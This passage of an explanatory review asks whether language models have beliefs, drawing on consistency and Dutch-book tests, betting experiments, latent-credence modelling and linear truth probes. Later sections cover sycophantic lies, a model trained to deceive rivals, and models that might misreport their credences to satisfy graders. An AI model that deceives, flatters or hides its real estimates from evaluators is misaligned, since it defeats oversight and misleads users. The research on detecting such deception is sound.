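| Monotonicity | A forecast world record never gets worse in later years. | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

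Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Bad violations of negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but bad violations of paraphrase rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. The instruction gave the model a routine for making two particular answers match, which a model can follow without having a settled view of the event.

More recent models are also consistent on some tests and inconsistent on others. In the English-language tests of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone. But they got the order wrong in 29 to 33 percent of the tests that checked whether a larger dose goes with a larger response.

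### Probabilities that do not add up

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can place bets at the corresponding odds that make money whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models' forecasts of stock returns for Dutch books, asking each question in a separate conversation.

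In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall in a range just below zero, 0.3833 for a range just above zero, and 0.8167 that it would fall in one or the other. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if its event happens and is priced at the model's probability. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges for 26.1 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps 1.1 cents.

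The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence doesn't require accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

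Some failures are much larger. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidence in four answers. Only one could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 100 percent. The average total was between 198 and 315 percent, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135 and 243 percent when they came from the user. The source of an answer is a poor reason to think it more likely, so these numbers probably measure something besides credence.

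The method of asking also affects the result. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared two ways of getting probabilities from the same copy of Qwen, an open model. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers read them from the model's first token, and by 0.122 when the model stated them in words. If the model has one credence in each statement, at least one of these methods measures it badly.

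*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation but often incoherent across separate ones. Within a conversation, a model can use the number it gave earlier to calculate a consistent next one. Coherence within a conversation shows that the model can apply the rules of probability. Separate conversations are a better test of whether a stable credence produces the answers.

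A credence should also change correctly when evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 percent chance of having a disease, and puts the rate of a certain symptom at 90 percent among people with the disease and 30 percent among people without it. If the patient turns out to have the symptom, the model's credence should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent, by Bayes' theorem. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from such updates. They found that some methods of having a model take in evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb.

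The rules of thumb often did better than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate. In the example, a model that jumped to 60 percent would be incoherent, but it would be right if the symptom actually occurs in only 15 percent of people without the disease. Alternatively, the model may never have used its stated figure of 30 percent when it judged the patient. In that case, the figure was a poor report of what the model relied on, and the incoherence is between the report and the judgment.

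*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable base models update more coherently. *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) found that larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities from evidence, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the outcome.

### Saying one thing and betting another

Coherent probabilities would be little evidence of belief if they didn't affect how a model acted. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) measured the confidence of seven models and then gave them decisions that should depend on it.

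In one experiment, the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that gives an event a 70 percent chance should bet on it if the market's odds imply 50 percent, and against it if they imply 85 percent. No model bet on the right side more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of their bets. But each model mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the goal it was supposed to maximize, so the bets weren't random.

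Six of the seven models bet on the right side of a fair coin toss, which suggests that they understood the task. But a fair coin has no likelier side, so this test can't detect the common mistake of betting on the likelier outcome instead of the one the odds undervalue. A model could have a settled credence and still make that mistake. The models also didn't see the market's odds until they had to bet, and those odds are evidence that could have changed their credences. A model that adopted the odds completely would have no reason to prefer either side. One that moved only partway toward them should still have bet in the same direction, so updating on the odds can explain only part of the result.

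In another experiment, the models could use a search tool if they were unsure of the answer to a trivia question. They generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but for some models and measures of confidence the two were almost unrelated. When a user told them that an answer was wrong, they were moderately more likely to keep it if they had been confident in it. Pal and colleagues suspect that the gaps between confidence and behavior arise partly because the measures miss the credence that a model acts on, and partly because the model has no fixed credence at all.

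A model's stated confidence can be stable and still have little influence on its decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that models' stated confidence hardly changed, as one would expect of a credence when only the stakes change. But the models kept answering questions when the penalty made declining the better choice. They would have scored higher if they had acted on their stated confidence.

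Judging a choice this way requires an assumption about the model's preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by asking whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its values, could hold the probabilities a model reports and make the choices it makes. This question leads to two tests.

One test is whether the reported probability reflects all the information about the outcome that affects the model's choice. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent probability of disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 50, the diagnoses contain information that the reports omit. The other test is whether choices shift consistently in one direction as the reported probability rises. A model that diagnoses a disease more often at 40 percent than at 20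 shouldn't diagnose it less often at 60 than at 40.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four medical tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of completeness, but the failures were small for the strongest models. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and about 15 percent for Llama. In nine combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction. One combination clearly violated this condition, and the other six were compatible with a weaker version of it.

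### One number behind sixteen answers

Any single answer may be a noisy sign of what a model believes, so Smolin and Wilder combine many answers in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They ask whether one hidden number for each case, z, can predict everything a model says and decides about that case. If it can, z does much of what a credence is supposed to do.

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case is a patient's profile, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the game of Werewolf, each case describes what one player knows, and the question is whether another player is secretly a werewolf. In the scientific domain, each case describes a survey experiment, and the question is whether one condition would produce a higher average response than the other.

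Each case comes with 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the event is, as a number, a range, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the standard to the model, and 12 specify it as a probability threshold, a bet, or the relative cost of two errors. These can amount to the same thing. If p is the probability of kidney disease, the following three instructions agree:

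- *Threshold.* Screen the patient if p is at least 33.3 percent.
- *Bet.* Win 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive if p is above 1/3.
- *Costs.* Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient. Not screening has an expected cost of 2p and screening has one of 1 − p, so screening is better if p is above 1/3.

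Smolin and Wilder repeat this with ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 percent.

If z could relate to the answers in any way at all, it could encode arbitrary behavior, because a single number can have endlessly many digits. Smolin and Wilder therefore require a simple relation. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0.

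The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. In the equation, a higher z always makes yes more likely. β_j sets how sharply the model switches from no to yes, and an infinitely large β_j would make it switch all at once. α_j and β_j together determine the value of z at which it switches. If β_j is 4 and α_j is 2.77, the model says yes 6 percent of the time when z is 0.2, 50 percent when z is 1/3, and 94 percent when z is 0.5.

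To test the equation, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three statements of probability alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, estimating z from the decisions to predict the statements. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, on a measure that extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

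A harder test is to predict decisions of a kind that the equation has never been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder use the same α and β for every framing and include the threshold τ_j that the prompt implies:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ_j)].

Researchers might fit this to thresholds and bets in Werewolf and the survey experiments, then predict how a model will respond to error costs in the medical cases. For the best models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. The answer to a single request for a numerical probability recovered more than 90 percent of the predictive performance obtained from the other answers. Weaker models were less accurate on both tests. They often required a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest models.

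Smolin and Wilder also tested whether z belongs to a model or to one particular run of it. Models can reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning varies between runs. For each of 30 cases per domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was and gave five separate estimates after each. Differences in the reasoning explained about half of the variation among estimates for the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning still helped predict decisions, but answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted them better. A model's estimate therefore depends partly on its weights and partly on the text it has just written.

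### Why the results differ

Some of the contrast with Pal and colleagues is due to newer models. Smolin and Wilder tested GPT-5.6 Terra, while the most capable model Pal and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were also less consistent. The studies also differ in what they count as consistent. Pal and colleagues treat one measurement as the model's credence and compare each bet with the best bet for that credence. Smolin and Wilder's main equation lets each decision have its own switching point. A model that accepts a 2:1 bet only when z is above 0.6 is not following the payoffs, but if it does so regularly, z still predicts its choices. Smolin and Wilder also don't ask for the probabilities of four mutually exclusive answers, so a model could do well on their test even if those probabilities added up to 200 percent.

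All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts also describe the case identically and tell the model to reason before answering, whereas one measure of confidence in Pal and colleagues' betting experiment came from a prompt that allowed only the letter T or F. A model that reasons first can write that a patient has about a 15 percent chance of kidney disease and then compare that number with the threshold. Its answers will be consistent if similar reasoning leads it to similar estimates each time. The model may therefore form its credence while answering instead of having it beforehand. This is compatible with belief, since people also work out opinions when asked. Without reasoning, the models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* could not reliably update their probabilities even in a simple artificial problem.

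### Whether belief requires consistency

People fail many of these tests. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman with a history of political activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, though they surely had beliefs about her. Skill doesn't require perfect consistency either. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela, a chess program far stronger than any person, occasionally gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image.

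Yamin and colleagues similarly point out that an agent's choices can follow the probabilities it reports even if those numbers break the laws of probability. They checked whether models' estimates for a whole group of possibilities matched the weighted average of their estimates for its parts. Models that did well on the tests of choice didn't necessarily do well on this check.

Having beliefs seems to require some consistency. Wilder argues in an essay that if an agent's response to one situation reveals nothing about its response to any other, it makes no sense to say the agent has beliefs. He also argues that we need some standard of rationality to attribute beliefs, though that standard can allow for errors, as it does with people.

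How much an inconsistency counts against a belief depends on its source. The check on Bayes' rule involves four separate estimates, and a person with a reasonable opinion about each could easily fail it. If a model reverses its answer when only the wording changes, that is stronger evidence against a belief, because the answer then seems to depend on the wording, though the model might still have a settled opinion on other topics. In the branching test, two runs that reasoned their way to 10 and 25 percent may be like two doctors who thought about the same patient separately. Their disagreement is evidence against a single credence in the weights, but each run may still act consistently on its own estimate.

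### Whether consistency is enough

The program that gives every series the same network is perfectly consistent under paraphrase, but it has no belief about any particular series. Questions about related facts would reveal this. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses answers to such questions as evidence for whether a model has a structured belief or only an isolated answer. Suppose a model with a structured belief gets each related question right 90 percent of the time, and one with only an isolated answer does so 60 percent of the time. If the questions are independent, five right answers multiply the odds of a structured belief by (0.9/0.6)⁵, or about 7.6.

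However, related questions don't distinguish the truth-teller from the grade-seeker if both are equally likely to answer them correctly. Consistent answers to more of these questions are stronger evidence that something organized produces them, but they don't help show that it is a belief about the subject rather than about what a grader would accept.

The hidden number z could be the model's own credence that a patient has kidney disease, or its estimate of what an expert would say or what a grader would mark as correct. A model that used the expert's probability in all 16 answers would produce the same pattern as one that used its own, and its choices would also carry over to new framings and domains. Smolin and Wilder found that adding a second hidden number barely improved their predictions. This is evidence against the model reporting one probability and acting on another, but not against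 it relying on the expert's probability throughout.

Choices alone don't even determine the level of z. In the equation, adding a constant to every logit(z) leaves the predicted choices unchanged if α_j falls by β_j times that constant. The same adjustment can offset multiplying the odds of every event by four, which is why the confident answerer, with odds of 4 to 1, was indistinguishable from the undecided answerer, with even odds. Smolin and Wilder set the scale by assuming that a model's numerical reports average out to z, so the level depends on taking those reports at face value.

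There is some reason for caution about treating a model's stated confidence as a measure of what it believes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well models' stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model would decline to answer. For Gemma 4 31B on a set of factual questions, one form of stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 for being right, which is barely better than guessing, and 0.94 for declining. Stated confidence of this kind would agree well with the model's choices because it measures readiness to answer. This objection is weaker against Smolin and Wilder, who ask about events such as kidney disease rather than a model's confidence in its own answer.

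Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both of their conditions, it behaves on the tested cases just as some roughly rational agent with the reported credences would. They describe this as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" it, and note that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

A dispositionalist might reasonably reply that a model that would use the expert's probability in every possible situation has adopted it as its own, as patients often do with a doctor's estimate. But 16 prompts do not cover every possible situation. Suppose a model expects its graders to follow an old guideline that underestimates kidney disease in thin patients. For one such patient, its own estimate might be 30 percent and the guideline's 10 percent. If it uses 10 percent in all its answers, they will be perfectly consistent and z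 will be 0.1. To discover the 30 percent, an experimenter would need a prompt that gives the model a reason to use it. A bet that awards points according to whether the patient has the disease looks like such a prompt, and Smolin and Wilder include several. But the points are imaginary, and a model that earned rewards from graders in training may treat the bet as another question to be graded.

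## Finding beliefs in a model's internal activity

Even if a model used the guideline's 10 percent in every answer about a thin patient's risk of kidney disease, its activations might reveal its own estimate of 30 percent, since it would have computed that number somewhere. Researchers look for such hidden states mainly with probes. Most of this research tests whether a model's activations show that it takes a statement to be true or false, which is simpler than measuring its credence.

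### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia". They run each statement through the model and copy the activations from one layer at the last token, because only that token's activations can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives only these numbers, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to working out whether a person believes a claim from a brain scan alone.

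A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) would get a sum of 2.5 and a score of 0.92. One with activations (−0.5, 1) would get a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12. If w separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

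Real layers are much larger. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on 1,116 statements about cities, using 4,096 activations from each layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. With more activations than statements, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its score on new statements is informative. Poulis and colleagues therefore kept another 478 statements for testing.

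In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes themselves create the distinction they report. They gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, as if it had never been trained. Four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals, but all four reached 1.0 with the model's real weights. The information therefore comes from the model's training.

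Learning to predict text could plausibly produce a truth direction, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that has detected one falsehood can therefore predict the following text better by expecting more. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues reproduced this effect in a one-layer model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). The model first memorized individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones. But a model could get much of the same benefit by tracking whether a text seems to come from a reliable kind of writer, which is not quite the same as tracking truth.

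### Learning from labeled statements

Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) introduced an influential early probe trained on labeled statements. The dataset had 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear formula. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell tried activations from five layers of two language models, each time training the probe on five subjects and testing it on the sixth. A probe that had learned only about the five training subjects would do badly on this test.

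*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Accuracy at the last layer ranged from 72 percent for statements about animals to 97 percent for an added set about capitals. *LUMOS* (2026) adapted the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring each of the four options and choosing the one with the highest score.

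Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The table gives the range of accuracies across three late layers.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations about the other subject |
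|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column were also trained on the original version of every negated test statement, correctly labeled, and still did only a little better than guessing. Scores below 50 percent suggest that a probe has learned something that usually correlates with truth in simple sentences. For example, if it had learned whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, it would classify the original sentence correctly but get the negated one wrong.

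Many properties other than truth would let a probe classify the original statements equally well. Levinstein and Herrmann's list includes being true and easy to verify online, being commonly believed, and being true or asserted in textbooks. Adding negated sentences to the training data rules out some of these properties. It can't rule out all of them, because researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and most of those are also in textbooks. They couldn't use "We are morally responsible for our choices," for example. Mistaken labels add to the problem. One of Azaria and Mitchell's statements is that humans have five senses, which many people believe but scientists could dispute. If the label for such a statement follows popular opinion, a probe that detects popular opinion fits the labels better than one that detects truth.

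Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster gets every prediction right by reversing what the uncle says, but these predictions are not the uncle's beliefs. A probe is trained to match the facts, so it could likewise turn a model's errors into correct answers.

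### Searching without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search, a method designed to work without labels. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. For each question, write one text that answers yes and one that answers no, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
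2. Run both through the model. From each set of activations, subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes".
3. Train a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalty stops a probe from achieving this by answering 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the penalties are 0 and 0.25. The total is zero if the probabilities are 1 and 0, in either order, so the method sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues labeled the groups true and false in whichever way gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could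 score below 50 percent.

The probes averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1 percent without the misleading questions and 83.8 percent with them. This was early evidence that activations can contain right answers when the output is wrong.

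When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to plain sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30B, the penalties were close to zero but accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although about half of each group was true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had subtracted the averages. They also point out that the probe's outputs can't be the model's credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a confidence penalty of 0.16, and training can reduce it to almost nothing by moving them to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is.

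In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If h is any feature that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can answer p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both penalties are zero. Every yes-or-no feature of the questions therefore satisfies the objective just as well as truth does.

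The theorem shows only that such probes are possible, and training might still favor truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews that a probe should sort into positive and negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, they added the opinion of someone called Alice to the prompt, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, yet almost half of them gave Alice's answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

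Farquhar and colleagues caution that some of these probes may not have detected Alice's opinion itself. When the prompt states her opinion, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. But they expect later methods to face the same general problem. A model can better predict what people write if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. A method that searches for consistent beliefs could then pick out the opinions of the role-player's astronomy teacher as easily as the role-player's own.

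### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein drew up their four standards for a belief partly in response to these failures. All four come in degrees.

| Standard | What the state should do | What the standard rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs | States too unreliable to explain why the model performs well |
| Coherence | Roughly obey logic and probability, across negations, combinations and rewordings | States that follow the form of a sentence, such as whether it contains "not" |
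| Uniformity | Take the same form across different subjects | A patchwork that researchers would have to decode separately for every subject |
| Use | Help determine the output in the way a belief would | Information that a probe can extract but the model ignores |

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe only for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues trained theirs only for a kind of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither is enough. If textbooks are right about every statement in the test, accuracy can't show whether a probe is detecting truth or agreement with textbooks. Researchers can test coherence even on questions nobody knows the answer to, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, because a coherent state can't represent the number as both even and odd. But a consistent set of false opinions would also pass this test.

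Uniformity is the most practical of the four criteria. A model might track truth in one way for cities and in another for arithmetic, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. But researchers want to apply probes where they don't know the answer, and only a uniform state would let them train a probe on cities and apply it to find what the model believes about other subjects. The use criterion requires the state to influence the model's behavior, which a probe alone can't test.

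Together the standards exclude far more than any one alone, but not everything. The grade-seeker's estimate of what its grader would accept is accurate about the 100 easy questions, coherent if the grader is, and the same for every subject, and it directly causes the grade-seeker's answers. A researcher who tested only easy questions would find that the estimate met all four standards.

### Negation and the depth of the network

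In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark tried to repair probes. They used simple, unambiguous statements, including negated ones, and a simpler probe whose direction runs from the average activations of false statements to the average activations of true ones. They concluded that sufficiently large language models represent truth linearly. But Herrmann and Levinstein report that the direction for statements like "Paris is in France" differed from the direction for their negations. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that models represent the truth of several types of statement separately, with no single truth feature.

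In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a different explanation involving two directions. True statements always score higher than false ones along the general direction. Along the polarity-dependent direction, they score higher when the statements are affirmative and lower when they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions, so it learns a mixture of them. In the following invented example, the polarity-dependent direction counts for three times as much as the general one.

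| Statement | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Paris is in Australia. (false) | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Australia. (true) | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | −1 | +3 | +2 |

The mixture ranks affirmative statements correctly and negated ones in reverse, which would explain scores below chance. Training on both types solves the problem because only the general direction fits both.

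Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the results varied with depth. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers it worked well on both kinds. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The two directions may therefore reflect a stage in how the model processes a sentence rather than a lasting feature of how it represents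 truth.

Layer depth can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama 2 7B, the probes did no better than chance on any subject. They beat chance on four subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in the 70B version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

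This is good evidence that the failure on negation was partly a limitation of older models, although an AUROC above 0.5 only means better than chance. It doesn't resolve Levinstein and Herrmann's wider objection, because a large model's representation of what textbooks say should also carry over to negated sentences. Anyone who knows that textbooks say Paris is in France also knows that they don't say it is in Australia.

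### Other tasks and other kinds of lie

If a truth direction were uniform, a probe trained on one task would work on others. Poulis and colleagues found that this is true of only some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, despite little surface similarity between the two. Probes did much worse when a statement required several steps. For example, checking the statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" against a list of five cities requires counting. A probe trained on such statements reached 0.82, but one trained on a version with two cities reached 0.57 on the five-city lists. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three operations.

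A low score here doesn't always mean that the probe has missed a belief. An 8-billion-weight model may not have worked out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 by the time it reaches the end of the equation, in which case there is no belief to find. This is less likely to explain the counting result, because the 0.82 shows that the activations contained information about whether the statements were true, in a form that the other probe couldn't use. The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of statements and found the probes less robust than earlier work had suggested.

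Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. This is somewhat different from whether a statement in the prompt is true, and closer to how likely the model is to succeed. They compared the probes for seven sets of questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions were above 0.7 and carried over well to each other's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject. Training on six sets didn't produce a probe that worked well on the seventh.

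In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements whose truth depends on definitions, observation, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity understates how alike two probes are. The model has 8,192 activations per layer, but these vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and differences between probes along the rest hardly affect their scores. A measure that accounts for this predicted how well a probe would generalize with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

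The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as the lie. A probe trained on these inverted cases had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it tended to rank them in reverse.

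The result on sycophancy may reflect the labels as much as the probes. A model given a different answer by someone with a doctorate in mathematics might come to believe it, and a probe that then scored the new answer as true would be reading the model's belief correctly. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on most of the other kinds of truth detected sycophancy better before post-training, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. Post-training may have changed how the model represents these answers, or made it easier to persuade.

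A probe trained on every kind of truth and lie together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. Their probe had seen examples of each kind it was tested on, while Azizian and colleagues left the test subject out of training, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. When Azizian and colleagues included the test subject, their joint probe did nearly as well as separate probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding up the separate probes' weights. A direction that works for every kind of lie in the training data may therefore be a sum of specific ones, and it might not detect a new kind. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model play honest and deceptive characters, reduced its activations to the few directions along which the characters differed most,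 and trained probes on those. These probes usually carried over better to new sets of deceptive answers, though some did worse on the set they were trained on.

### Perfect aliasing

Some researchers have found that truth probes score below chance on models trained or told to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show that the probe's training labels can produce the same result, so a below-chance score does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth from the probe or stopped representing it.

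In the game, the prompt gives a model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the false one. It replies with one of two letters. Each game's prompt assigns the letters to the values anew, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

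| User | True value | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, by reinforcement learning. The model gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to an ally. It gained 1.5 points for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. After training, it lied to rivals every time and told allies the truth at least 99.8 percent of the time.

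Jayabahu then trained linear probes on the activations from which the model computes its answer, labeling each game with the true value. The first probe was trained on about 350 games with allies. On about 150 new games with rivals, its AUROC at the last layer averaged 0.006 across three separately trained copies of the model. The second probe was trained on 700 games with allies and rivals, and its AUROC on the same test activations was 1.000 for all three copies.

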